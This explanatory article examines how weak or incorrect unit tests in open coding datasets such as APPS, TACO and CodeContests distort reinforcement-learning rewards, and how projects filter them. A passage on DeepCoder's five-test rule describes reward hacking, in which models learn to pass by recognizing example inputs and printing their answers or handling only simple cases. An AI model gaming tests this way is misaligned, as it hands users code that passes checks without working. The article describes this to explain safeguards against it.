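# Filtering coding problems with weak or incorrect unit tests from open reinforcement-learning datasets

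## How unit tests become rewards in reinforcement learning for code

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a grader gives the answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-reward answers more likely. When the answers are computer programs, the grader is usually a set of unit tests. A unit test, or test case, pairs an input with the output a correct program should give, or with a rule for judging the program's output. The test cases stored with a problem make up its test suite, and a program that passes the whole suite counts as correct.

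Many test suites in the public datasets are too small, too easy or wrong. As a result, some wrong programs pass and some correct ones fail, and the model learns from these incorrect scores. Since early 2025, several open projects have filtered out the problems whose tests they do not trust and trained on the rest.

Unit tests can score code without a trained judge. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which scores answers with a learned model of human preferences, from RLVR, which scores them with a program, such as a unit test. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the AI company DeepSeek used test cases to score answers to problems from the practice site LeetCode, and called scoring by fixed rules "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Fixed rules are harder to exploit than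 a learned judge, but a test suite will still pass an incorrect program, even without manipulation, if none of its inputs make the program fail.

### From a problem to a reward of 0 or 1

A training problem consists of a written statement, a test suite and often one or more reference solutions, which are programs accepted as correct that can be used to check the tests. The model sees only the statement, plus a function header if the problem supplies one. It writes out its reasoning and then a program. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the training software samples several per problem. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, a report on two NVIDIA models, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 8 or 16.

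Software then extracts the code from the answer and passes it to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code safely. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two problem formats. Some problems require a complete program that reads and prints text, while others require a function whose return value the tester compares with the expected one. The sandbox built for the Skywork-OR1 models, described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), handles both. It first parses the program and immediately returns a failure if the syntax is invalid. It then runs the tests and kills any test process that uses more than 50 GB of memory (some of the generated programs leaked memory).

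In AceReason-Nemotron, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test in the suite within the time limit, and 0 otherwise. With 64 parallel workers, Chen and colleagues needed about 552 seconds to grade 1,024 programs, compared with about 4 seconds for 1,024 answers to math problems. A longer test suite therefore slows training.

Rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes would be more lenient, but that fraction is a poor guide to whether the program works. A program that always prints NO passes every test whose answer is NO. On introductory problems, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-Neo 2.7B, the best of their models, passed 14.68% of the test cases but fully solved 3.90% of the problems. Prime Intellect did use a looser standard for *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), keeping solutions that passed 90% of their tests, but these were for fine-tuning, in which a model imitates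 worked examples instead of earning rewards.

Under the all-tests rule, each extra test helps by giving a wrong program one more chance to fail. But if even one test in a suite of a hundred has a mistaken expected output, every correct program gets a reward of 0.

### Three kinds of grading error

In a small example problem, a program must read a list of up to 200,000 integers and print the largest minus the smallest, or 0 if the list is empty.

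One program subtracts the list's minimum from its maximum but has no special case for an empty list, so it crashes when given one. If no test in the suite contains an empty list, the program passes. A wrong program that passes the test suite is called a false positive.

Another program compares every pair of numbers and keeps the greatest difference. Its answers are always right, but for 200,000 numbers it makes about 20 billion comparisons. The contest site's official tests would include a list that long, and the program would run out of time. It would still pass a stored suite whose longest list has fifty numbers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's report on its competitive-programming system, calls this a slow positive.

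A third program is correct and fast, but one test in the suite expects 5 where the true answer is 6, so the program gets 0. It is a false negative, a correct program that the test suite or the grading software rejects. The grading software can cause false negatives even when every test is right. If the task were instead to "print the positions of two numbers that differ the most", several answers might be valid, but a grader that compares text would accept only the stored one. Such problems need a checker, a small program that judges whether an output is valid (contest sites call it a special judge). The Skywork-OR1 sandbox could not handle these problems. He, Liu and colleagues also found that another open sandbox, from the PRIME project, occasionally failed correct solutions that theirs graded properly.

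The stored suites miss so much mostly because the official tests are unavailable. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collected problems from 13 contest platforms and found that for most of them the human-written tests are proprietary and cannot be downloaded. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, shows its tests after a contest, but Li, Choi and colleagues point out that it cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters, which removes the long inputs that catch slow programs.

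Some slow programs time out only on inputs that are both large and structured in a particular way. He, Choi and colleagues give the example of adding up the path lengths from every node of a weighted tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the naive program finishes in time even on large ones. It times out only on a large tree shaped like a chain, which a random generator will almost never produce.

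### How a wrong score changes the model

Most of the open projects turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the other rollouts on the same problem as the yardstick. For rollout *i* in a group,

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

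Every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *MGE-PO* (2026) still starts from this formula, but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal.

Suppose eight rollouts on the list problem produce three correct programs and five wrong ones, including the one that crashes on an empty list. If the tests catch the crash, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, and the advantages are computed from these values. If the tests miss it, four programs pass, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

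| Rollouts | Advantage if the suite catches the crash | Advantage if the suite misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 correct programs | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| 1 program that crashes on an empty list | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| 4 other wrong programs | −0.77 | −1.00 |

(These figures divide by eight in the variance. Software that divides by seven gets slightly smaller ones.)

The crashing program's advantage changes from negative to the same positive value as a correct program's, and the correct programs' advantages shrink by about 23%. This shrinkage is unavoidable because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. A slow positive produces the same numbers because the reward doesn't record why a program passed.

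The effect is worse when the problem is hard and all eight programs are wrong. An accurate test suite gives all eight a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. He, Liu and colleagues exclude such groups from the training batch. If the suite wrongly passes one program, that program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The strongest training signal in the group then reinforces a wrong program, with no correct attempt to counteract it.

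A false negative reverses the sign. If all eight programs are correct but the grader rejects one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65. If a mistaken test rejects all eight, the computing time spent on the group is wasted. If one wrong program happens to print the output that the mistaken test expects and the other seven are rejected, the wrong program gets +2.65.

These numbers are large partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) separately criticized this division as a bias that weights questions differently by difficulty, and proposed a variant without it, Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for large groups: if a fraction *p* of rollouts pass, GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)). This weight is 2 when half the rollouts pass and grows without limit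 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Dropping the division shrinks the lone false positive's advantage from 2.65 to 0.875, but that advantage is still positive and the largest in the group, so better tests are still needed.

### Where the problems and their tests come from

Nearly all the open training sets draw on the same few collections, and the collections draw on each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues built APPS (May 2021), the oldest of these datasets, to measure models. They gathered 10,000 problems and 131,777 test cases from sites including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, and split the problems evenly into a training half and a test half. The test half averages 21.2 test cases per problem, though some problems have only two. That leaves an average of about 5 per problem in the training half, which is the part later projects reused.

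Li, Choi and colleagues released CodeContests with AlphaCode in 2022. It combines problems scraped from Codeforces with two earlier public datasets, for a total of 13,328 training problems. On average, a training problem has 2 example tests from its statement, about 15 hidden tests from the site and 79 tests that the team generated. To generate a test, they mutated an existing input (for example, by adding to or subtracting from an integer, or swapping characters) and ran 30 correct programs on the result. If all 30 gave the same output, the input and that output became a test. Mutating a short input mostly gives another short input, which is presumably one reason slow programs still passed the tests for many problems.

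Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) built *TACO*, the largest of the three datasets, with 26,443 problems, including much of the other two. By their count, 24.3% of the problems come from APPS alone, 32.7% from CodeContests alone, and 13.4% appear in both. Only 29.5% were new, taken from CodeChef, Codeforces, HackerRank and GeeksforGeeks. To strengthen the test suites, they had GPT-4 write inputs and again kept those on which 30 correct programs agreed. According to the paper, this continued until each problem had at least 200 tests. But the paper reports averages of 202.3 tests for the 1,000 test problems and 51.6 for the 25,443 training problems, so the training set cannot have met that target.

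LeetCode has no single standard dataset, and teams have assembled their own collections, at first for evaluation. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), for example, collected recent contest problems from the site, with 100 test cases for each. A later collection supplied 2,700 of the training problems in Skywork-OR1.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1*, announced on 6 February 2025, lists 144,000 coding problems, but the company started from about 36,000 in APPS, CodeContests, TACO and a Codeforces dataset. It then had a language model rewrite Python problems for JavaScript, Rust and C++. This added no independent tests, so a weak test suite in TACO could appear four times.

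LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues started in 2024, is primarily a benchmark. It collects recent problems from sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder and sorts them by release date, so that developers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. Some projects also trained on its problems. The sandboxes of both AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1 derive from its test-running code.

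These numbers are small by the standards of language-model training, so discarding problems is a significant loss. *KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the limited scale of human-written collections as the main constraint and instead provides 447,000 machine-written problems, with machine-written solutions and an average of 7.5 tests per problem.

### The projects that filtered

The filtering projects appeared within a few months of each other, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 without the training data. Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce R1 openly, began that month, and its team later described a "code verifiability crisis" in the available datasets. Code-R1, by Jiawei Liu and Lingming Zhang, followed in early 2025. DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on problems from TACO, LiveCodeBench and other sources, came out in April. The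 reports on Skywork-OR1 and AceReason-Nemotron date from May.

He, Liu and colleagues tried TACO and two other popular collections as they were, got unsatisfactory results, and then went back to TACO and LeetCode with stricter checks. Chen and colleagues instead judged the machine-written tests in sets like TACO too unreliable for reinforcement learning, and made a new collection of problems from AtCoder, LeetCode, Aizu and similar sites where strong tests were public. By August 2025, *Klear-Reasoner* was using data from both projects and filtering it again.

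## How often wrong programs pass the tests in APPS, TACO and CodeContests

Wrong programs seldom pass the tests on easy problems, but on hard problems they can outnumber the correct programs that pass. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the *HARDTESTGEN* paper, ran programs from a 7-billion-parameter model against TACO's tests. Of the programs that passed, 99.48% were correct on the easiest AtCoder problems, compared with 21.67% on the hardest group.

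The error rate for TACO depends on who wrote the programs as well as on the tests, so no single rate can account for both results.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive share

To measure a test suite, researchers treat it as a classifier that sorts programs into passes and failures. They take the contest site's official verdict on each program as the truth and count how often the suite agrees. Two fractions describe the result:

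precision = correct programs that pass / all programs that pass

recall = correct programs that pass / all correct programs

In training, a precision of 60% means that 40% of the rewards go to wrong programs (false positives). A recall of 75% means that a quarter of the correct programs get a reward of 0.

Some papers use a different pair of measures. *AetherCode* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of contest problems, combines recall (under the name "true positive rate") with the true negative rate, the fraction of wrong programs that the suite rejects. In this section, *f* is the fraction of wrong programs that pass, or one minus the true negative rate. Statisticians call *f* the false positive rate, but some papers on coding datasets use that name for the false-positive share, and the two values can differ greatly.

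Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's programs are correct, and the suite has recall *r*. Then *pr* of all the programs are correct and pass, while (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. So

false-positive share = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a suite with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, which passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, tests 1,000 programs from each of two models. The strong model writes 800 correct programs, of which 720 pass, and 200 wrong ones, of which 20 pass, so 2.7% of its 740 passing programs are wrong. The weak model writes 50 correct programs, of which 45 pass, and 950 wrong ones, of which 95 pass, so 68% of its 140 passing programs are wrong.

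Dividing the wrong passes by the correct ones gives a simpler version:

wrong passes per correct pass = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*f* / *r*)

The first factor depends on the model and the problem, and the second depends mostly on the test suite. For this suite, *f*/*r* is 1/9, so most passing programs are wrong when fewer than one program in ten is correct.

During training, *p* varies from problem to problem. The false-positive share is highest on problems the model rarely solves, which are also the problems where GRPO gives a lone passing program its largest advantage.

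Even *f* depends partly on whether models or people wrote the programs. He et al. found that 30.0% of the wrong programs from their three models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs. A suite of small inputs passes slow programs, so it will tend to pass a larger share of models' wrong programs than of people's.

### TACO and CodeContests tests on 1,253 problems

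He and colleagues picked 653 AtCoder problems that appeared in both TACO and their own dataset, and 600 Codeforces problems that appeared in TACO, CodeContests and their own dataset. For each problem, they sampled 10 programs each from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and GPT-4o. For Codeforces, they added 10 human submissions per problem from a public collection of Python programs with official verdicts.

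The team ran the AtCoder programs on a partial archive of the official tests, which AtCoder used to publish. They submitted the model-written Codeforces programs to Codeforces. Programs that are too slow fail official judging, so the false positives here include slow positives.

The table gives precision in percent, from the easiest group of problems to the hardest. The groups follow a seven-level scale from Luogu, a Chinese practice site, and the hardest group starts at level 4.

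| Programs from | TACO tests, AtCoder | TACO tests, Codeforces | CodeContests tests, Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99.48 → 21.67 | 89.64 → 9.82 | 85.74 → 6.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 99.82 → 39.33 | 80.67 → 25.76 | 79.70 → 18.68 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 → 62.07 | 99.58 → 62.64 | 99.47 → 58.28 |
| Human contestants | no data | 96.28 → 62.23 | 94.15 → 56.80 |

On the hardest Codeforces problems, the same TACO tests have a precision (the share of passing programs that are correct) of about 10% for programs from a 7B model and 63% for programs from GPT-4o, a better model. The introduction to *HARDTESTS* gives TACO a false positive rate above 90% on difficult problems, but that figure is the share of the 7B model's passing programs that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the share is 37%.

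On one AtCoder problem, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a slow positive similar to the one in the earlier list example. The program looped over every pair of numbers to sum their products, and it finished in time because the lists in TACO's tests were short.

TACO's tests also reject many correct programs. Average recall on AtCoder was 72.53% for the 7B model and 71.37% for GPT-4o. Even on the easiest AtCoder problems, recall for the 7B model was only 77.09%, so nearly a quarter of its correct programs get no reward, although almost every program that does get one is correct.

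Some of these rejections come from comparing outputs as text. Another AtCoder problem asks for the quotient of two integers and allows an error of up to 0.001. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a correct program that prints ten decimal places. It passed the official tests but failed TACO's, because the stored answer had a different number of digits and TACO supplies no checker. A grader that compared numbers within a tolerance would have accepted it, so projects that train on TACO can accept more correct programs without changing the tests.

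The figures for the hardest problems come from few correct programs. The 7B model's percentages on AtCoder match 19 correct programs, 13 of which passed TACO's tests along with 47 wrong programs, so a single correct program moves recall by five points. The averages weight each difficulty group equally, so these 19 programs count as much as the many correct programs on easy problems. In the revised paper, which He and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, precision on the hardest AtCoder group is 26% and average recall is 77.09%. The small numbers make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't undermine the main finding. On the hardest Codeforces problems, the percentages fit 27 correct programs among the 275 that passed.

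The Codeforces figures may also overstate how often the tests are wrong. The team submitted 5% of the programs where the three datasets' tests agreed and 50% where they conflicted, then computed precision and recall from the combined results. They describe no reweighting to correct for this. Whenever two suites disagree about a program, at least one is wrong, so oversampling disagreements would inflate the error rate. The AtCoder figures avoid this problem because they didn't require submitting programs to a site.

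He and colleagues did not test either dataset exactly as released. They removed the official tests that TACO includes for some AtCoder and Codeforces problems, to make the comparison fair to their own machine-written tests. From CodeContests they used only the tests that DeepMind generated by mutation, leaving out the hidden tests from the site. Adding tests never lets more wrong programs pass, so both datasets as released pass at most as many wrong programs as the table implies. The measurement should apply directly to TACO problems that have no official tests.

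### Where the figures of 60% and 46% come from

Papers on test quality also often report that 60% of the programs passing APPS tests are wrong and that 46% of those passing CodeContests tests are too slow. Both figures come from the AlphaCode paper, but the second is a misquotation.

For each dataset, Li, Choi and colleagues randomly chose 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had solved according to the tests. They checked one passing program per problem by hand to see whether it was wrong, or correct but too slow.

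| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 46% counts wrong and slow programs together. Slow programs alone make up 42%, or 21 of the 50. *HARDTESTS* cites 46% as the fraction that are correct but too slow, which mistakenly includes two wrong programs. Official verdicts also reject slow programs, so the combined figures, 70% for APPS and 46% for CodeContests, are the ones to compare with those from AtCoder and Codeforces.

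The tests that Li and colleagues added eliminated almost all of the wrong programs but did much less to filter out slow ones. The share of passing programs that were slow rose from 26% to 42%, partly because fewer wrong programs remained among them.

With 50 programs per dataset, the percentages are rough. A 95% confidence interval for the APPS figure runs from about 45% to 74%, and for the 4% figure from under 1% to about 14%.

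The programs also came from a model that was very weak by later standards. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem for APPS and a million for CodeContests, and a problem entered the pool if any sample passed. By the formula, if one program in 10,000 is correct and the suite passes every correct program, the false-positive share reaches 60% when only 1.5 in 10,000 wrong programs pass. Citing 60% as the chance that an APPS suite accepts a wrong program therefore confuses the false-positive share with *f*.

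The training problems in both datasets probably have weaker tests than the problems in the table, which matters for reinforcement learning. The CodeContests figures come from validation problems, which average 190 generated tests each, while the training problems average 79. Li and colleagues also removed validation and test problems that had too few tests or the same answer to every test, but they didn't filter the training problems this way. For APPS, the sampled problems averaged about 21 tests, against about 5 in the training half. Weaker tests would raise the share, while a stronger model would lower it by being right more often.

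### Audits with human submissions

Later audits used far more programs, mostly from human contestants. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CodeContests with 1.72 million submissions that already had official verdicts. It sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs per problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least 10 of each. The evaluation took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

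The worst errors were rejections of correct programs. *CodeContests+* reports that the test suites for more than 4,000 of the problems passed at most 10% of their correct programs. These suites also rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs, so an audit that looked only at wrong programs would have rated them highly, just as it would give a perfect true negative rate to a suite that rejects every program.

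Wang and colleagues traced the rejections to missing checkers for problems with several valid answers and to invalid inputs, which break the rules in the problem statement. A correct program can crash or print nonsense on an invalid input, such as a graph with a cycle in a problem that rules out cycles. The team had a language model write a validator for each problem to check inputs against its rules, and only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed.

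*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on sampling many answers per problem, had already described both causes. Its example of an invalid input is a zero where the input should be a positive integer.

DeepMind checked that 30 correct programs gave the same output for each input, but this doesn't guarantee that the input is valid. The outputs would also match if, for example, all 30 programs crashed and printed nothing. It is unclear whether this happened often enough to explain thousands of unusable test suites.

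These results are hard to reconcile with the average recall of 84% to 93% that He and colleagues measured across three models for CodeContests tests on Codeforces. If two-fifths of the suites reject almost every correct program, average recall across all problems can't be much above 65%. The difference in samples may explain part of the gap. The 600 Codeforces problems had to appear in three datasets, including one for which the team had managed to generate new tests, which may have excluded many of the awkward problems.

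*AutoCode* (2025) compared CodeContests, TACO, HardTests (the dataset from *HARDTESTS*) and CodeContests+ on the 7,538 problems they share. These include interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge, so a fixed list of inputs and outputs doesn't work. The paper's own tests had a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 14.1%, about half the best earlier rates, which were therefore near 7% and 28%. If "false positive rate" has its usual statistical meaning here, the 7% is *f*, and the false-positive share for a weak model would be much higher.

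Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, separated weak tests from invalid ones. They selected 2,000 problems at random from CodeContests+, removed invalid inputs from every suite, and ran C++ submissions with the same compilers and settings as Codeforces so that time limits and crashes would match. The table covers the half of the problems that have a single correct output for each input. Its last two columns apply the formula to the measured rates, for a model that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time.

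| Test suite | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | False-positive share, 80% correct | False-positive share, 10% correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | 98.96% | 23.67% | 5.6% | 68% |
| HardTests | 98.33% | 20.75% | 5.0% | 66% |
| TACO | 96.46% | 16.30% | 4.1% | 60% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% | 14.28% | 3.6% | 57% |

Once the invalid inputs are removed, the CodeContests tests accept nearly every correct program on these problems. This supports the view that invalid inputs caused many of the rejections Wang and colleagues found. On the other 1,000 problems, which need a checker, the CodeContests and TACO tests still rejected 15% and 17% of correct programs, even with improved checkers supplied by Shi and colleagues.

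The differences between suites are small next to the difference between the two models. Switching from CodeContests to CodeContests+ lowers the weak model's false-positive share by 11 points, and a majority of its passing programs are still wrong. (These shares assume that a model's wrong programs pass as often as a human's. Models write more slow programs, so the true shares may be higher.)

In this table, TACO is better than HardTests at rejecting wrong programs, which reverses the result from *HARDTESTS*. But the two studies partly agree, because He and colleagues also found that TACO's tests had slightly higher average precision than their own on human submissions, 81.47% against 79.08%. HardTests had a large advantage only on model-written programs, particularly those from the two smaller models. Shi and colleagues used human submissions throughout and don't report removing official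 tests from TACO, so both choices would favor TACO. For reinforcement learning, the results on model-written programs are the better guide, since those are the programs the tests have to grade.

Almost all of these audits come from teams presenting their own test suites, and the team's own suite usually scores best. Their comparisons between older datasets are less likely to be biased, because the teams had less reason to favor TACO over CodeContests or the reverse.

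The audits that rely on official verdicts inherit any mistakes in them. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) presents Arbiter, an AI agent that judges programs by searching for inputs that break them. Arbiter found such inputs for two submissions that had scored 100 on the official USA Computing Olympiad tests. One solved the main counting task and then ran a cleanup loop whose length grew with the square of the largest group's size, so a large enough group pushed it past the time limit. The other used a number that could occur as a real value to mean "no value yet".

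When a test suite rejects a wrong program that the dataset labels correct, an audit counts a false negative, so the strictest suites appear to have lower recall than they do. Shi and colleagues say this is why their strengthened suite accepts only 95.86% of officially correct programs on the single-answer problems. Expert programmers checked a random 600 of the added tests and found all of them valid, so the explanation is plausible for at least part of the 4% or so that the suite rejects.

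## Requiring a minimum number of tests

The simplest filter for weak test suites counts the tests in each suite and drops problems with too few. It needs no reference solution and runs no programs, so a short script can apply it to a whole dataset. DeepCoder kept only problems with at least five tests, and other projects have used the same minimum or a higher one. A minimum removes the weakest suites, but once a suite has a handful of tests, their number matters much less than the kinds of input they contain.

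### DeepCoder's five-test rule

Agentica, an open-source reinforcement-learning project, and the model platform Together AI developed DeepCoder. In the blog post announcing it, *DeepCoder* (April 2025), Luo, Tan and colleagues report that they first tried problems from APPS, TACO, CodeContests, KodCode and LeetCode. Some were too easy for their model, and others had flawed or missing tests, which gave misleading rewards and destabilized training. The team then compiled its own set of about 24,000 problems. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of the release, *Open, Compact Code Generator*, they removed problems with fewer than five tests and those whose included solutions failed a test.

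The minimum was meant to prevent reward hacking, which the news story *Open-source AI matches coding abilities of proprietary models* describes as models learning to game simple tests. A problem statement usually includes one or more example inputs with their answers, and the datasets often store those examples among the tests. If a suite's only two tests are both examples from the statement, a program can pass by recognizing the inputs and printing their answers. CodeContests training problems average two example tests each, so a suite of five will usually include some tests that aren't in the problem statement.

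Together AI gave a similar reason for not awarding partial credit. If a program earned a reward of K/N for passing K of N tests, the model might learn to print the answers to the public tests or write programs that handle only simple cases.

Some problems have hundreds of tests, so DeepCoder's grader runs between 5 and 15 on each program, choosing those with the longest inputs. A program has to pass all of them to get a reward of 1. The time limit is 6 to 12 seconds.

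Picking the longest inputs is a reasonable way to catch slow programs, but it can throw away the tests that catch other mistakes. In the earlier example of printing the largest number in a list minus the smallest, it would keep the list of 200,000 numbers and drop the empty list. The prompts that He and colleagues wrote for generating tests contain two more examples:

- One problem gives an integer from 1 to 100 and asks whether it is the sum of two positive even integers. A program that answers "Yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2, which is one of the shortest possible inputs.
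- Another asks whether repeated multiplication by 2 or 3 can turn *n* into *m*. A brute-force search takes longest when *n* is tiny and *m* is close to 500 million. Such a pair takes up less text than a typical random pair, in which both numbers have eight or nine digits.

Nous Research later trained *NousCoder-14B* on the same 24,000 problems, but its grader ran every stored test, with a limit of 15 seconds and 4 GB of memory. The team considered running the three to five longest tests first and stopping at the first failure. This would have saved work on wrong programs without changing any verdict, but starting a separate container for each test added too much overhead. NousCoder-14B and DeepCoder started from different base models, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the extra tests helped.

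### Thresholds in other projects

A public script in the training recipes for CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, shows how little the count rule involves. The script, by the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, ISCAS (2025), prepares a Prime Intellect dataset for reinforcement learning. For each problem, it does the following:

1. It checks that the problem has a reference solution formatted as Python code.
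2. It reads the stored tests and checks that their language is Python.
3. It checks that there are at least five tests (a constant named `TEST_CASES_THRESHOLD` holds the number), and that the first one has an input and an output.
4. If any check fails, it replaces the problem with a blank entry. At the end, it deletes all the blank entries.

The script never runs the reference solution or compares the tests with each other, so five copies of one test would satisfy it.

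Real suites can come close to this. In Short Sort, a Codeforces problem in DeepCoder's data, three cards labeled a, b and c are in some order, and the program must decide whether at most one swap can sort them. The cards have only six possible orders, and the first stored test includes all six, because Codeforces often packs many small cases into one input. The next four tests repeat orders from the first. The first test alone checks as much as all five together, but a suite containing only that test would fail the minimum.

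Projects with the same threshold don't always count the same tests. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) takes its coding problems from DeepCoder, CodeContests and a Codeforces dataset. Its filter deletes the examples in the problem statement, then requires at least five remaining tests. This is stricter than DeepCoder's rule because a program can't pass by memorizing the examples, however many there are. When a problem appeared in both DeepCoder and one of the other datasets, the team kept the other dataset's version because those datasets had added more tests.

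*ACECODER* (2025) used tests written by a language model. According to He and colleagues, the model writes 20 inputs with their outputs, a stronger model writes a solution, and a filter deletes every test that the solution fails. The filter then drops problems with fewer than five tests left. Here a low count means the two models disagreed on most of the outputs, which could indicate an unclear problem statement or a wrong solution.

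The five-test minimum predates all of these projects. For the validation and test problems in CodeContests, Li and colleagues required at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs among them. DeepCoder's minimum doesn't require different outputs, so it would accept a problem with five tests whose answers are all NO.

Some projects require more tests. *Klear-Reasoner* dropped problems with fewer than 16 tests, on the grounds that they are more prone to false positives. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), a benchmark that asks models to judge whether programs are correct, required more than 20 tests for introductory problems, more than 80 for interview-level problems and more than 40 for competition problems. Only 457 of its 5,000 problems remained. Losing 91% of the problems is acceptable for a benchmark if the remaining labels are more accurate, but usually not for a training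 set.

Other projects filtered problems without requiring a minimum number of tests. The Skywork-OR1 team asked for "comprehensive" tests but gave no number. Chen and colleagues used four filtering rules for AceReason-Nemotron. One removed problems whose tests let incorrect solutions pass, regardless of how many tests there were. *CodeContests+* lists eight kinds of problem to remove, such as those without a correct submission or with unclear requirements, and none depends on the number of tests. The data checks in *SRPO* (2025) set a maximum instead, running each solution on up to 10 tests.

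### What more tests do to the pass rate

Suppose each test has a probability *q* of catching a particular wrong program, independently of the other tests. The program survives one test with probability 1 − *q*, so for *k* tests

probability of passing the suite = (1 − *q*)^*k*

The value of *q* depends on the bug. The program that answers "Yes" for every even number fails on one of 100 possible inputs, so for random tests *q* is 0.01. It would take 69 random tests to have a 50% chance of catching it.

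Some wrong programs may fail only on a kind of input that the test suite lacks. Suppose this is true of 20% of wrong programs, and each test independently catches each of the others with probability 0.5. The share of wrong programs that pass all *k* tests is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^*k*.

| Wrong programs | 1 test | 5 tests | 20 tests | 80 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* = 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
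| *q* = 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.02% |
| *q* = 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| Mixture: 20% never caught, 80% with *q* = 0.5 | 60% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

In the mixture, going from one test to five removes most of the false positives that any number of similar tests could remove. Adding more tests can lower the pass rate of wrong programs by at most another 2.5 points. If a model is right 10% of the time and every correct program passes, 84% of passing programs are wrong with one test, 67% with five, and 64% with twenty.

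The 20% figure is hypothetical but not extreme. Slow programs alone made up 30% of the models' wrong programs in *HARDTESTS*, and a suite with only small inputs would miss nearly all of them.

The second row gives the strongest argument for a higher threshold. If most bugs affect about a tenth of inputs, five tests let 59% of the wrong programs through and *Klear-Reasoner*'s 16 would let through about 19%. But this assumes that the tests are independent. Tests in the same suite often resemble each other, and near-copies of one input catch hardly more bugs than the original does. Li and colleagues warned that a high average number of tests doesn't show that a dataset's tests are exhaustive, partly because some of them cover similar cases.

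By the same arithmetic, larger suites are more likely to reject correct programs. If each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of five has a 95% chance of containing no mistakes, while a suite of 80 has a 45% chance. A high minimum used alone therefore selects the problems most likely to have a wrong test. DeepCoder's check with official solutions reduces this risk.

Removing bad tests lowers the count again. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs generated tests on programs known to be correct, and flags a test if more than 20% of those programs time out or more than 40% crash or print a wrong answer. The timeout filter can delete at most 25% of a problem's generated tests, and the other filter at most 30% of the rest. Together, these limits set a minimum proportion of generated tests that survive, 52.5%. But if more than half of a problem's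 tests are bad, some of the bad ones stay unless another step removes the whole problem. According to the paper, removing too many problems with troublesome tests could also leave mostly easy ones, whose original tests were already adequate.

### Small, regular and targeted inputs

He et al. measured how much different kinds of test contribute. Their pipeline, HARDTESTGEN, produces three kinds. For the first, a language model directly writes ten small inputs, each no longer than 300 characters. For the second, the model writes a program that generates random inputs across the full range the problem allows. This program runs 20 times, or 10 times per type of answer if the answers fall into categories such as YES and NO. For the third, the model describes several flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. Each generator runs 10 times.

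The table gives precision in percent as the suite grows.

| Programs and problems | Small inputs only | Plus regular inputs | Plus targeted inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest AtCoder group | 10.40 | 58.06 | 60.00 |
| GPT-4o, hardest AtCoder group | 45.56 | 79.00 | 84.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, second-easiest Codeforces group | 34.90 | 40.70 | 93.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest Codeforces group | 5.24 | 33.75 | 50.00 |

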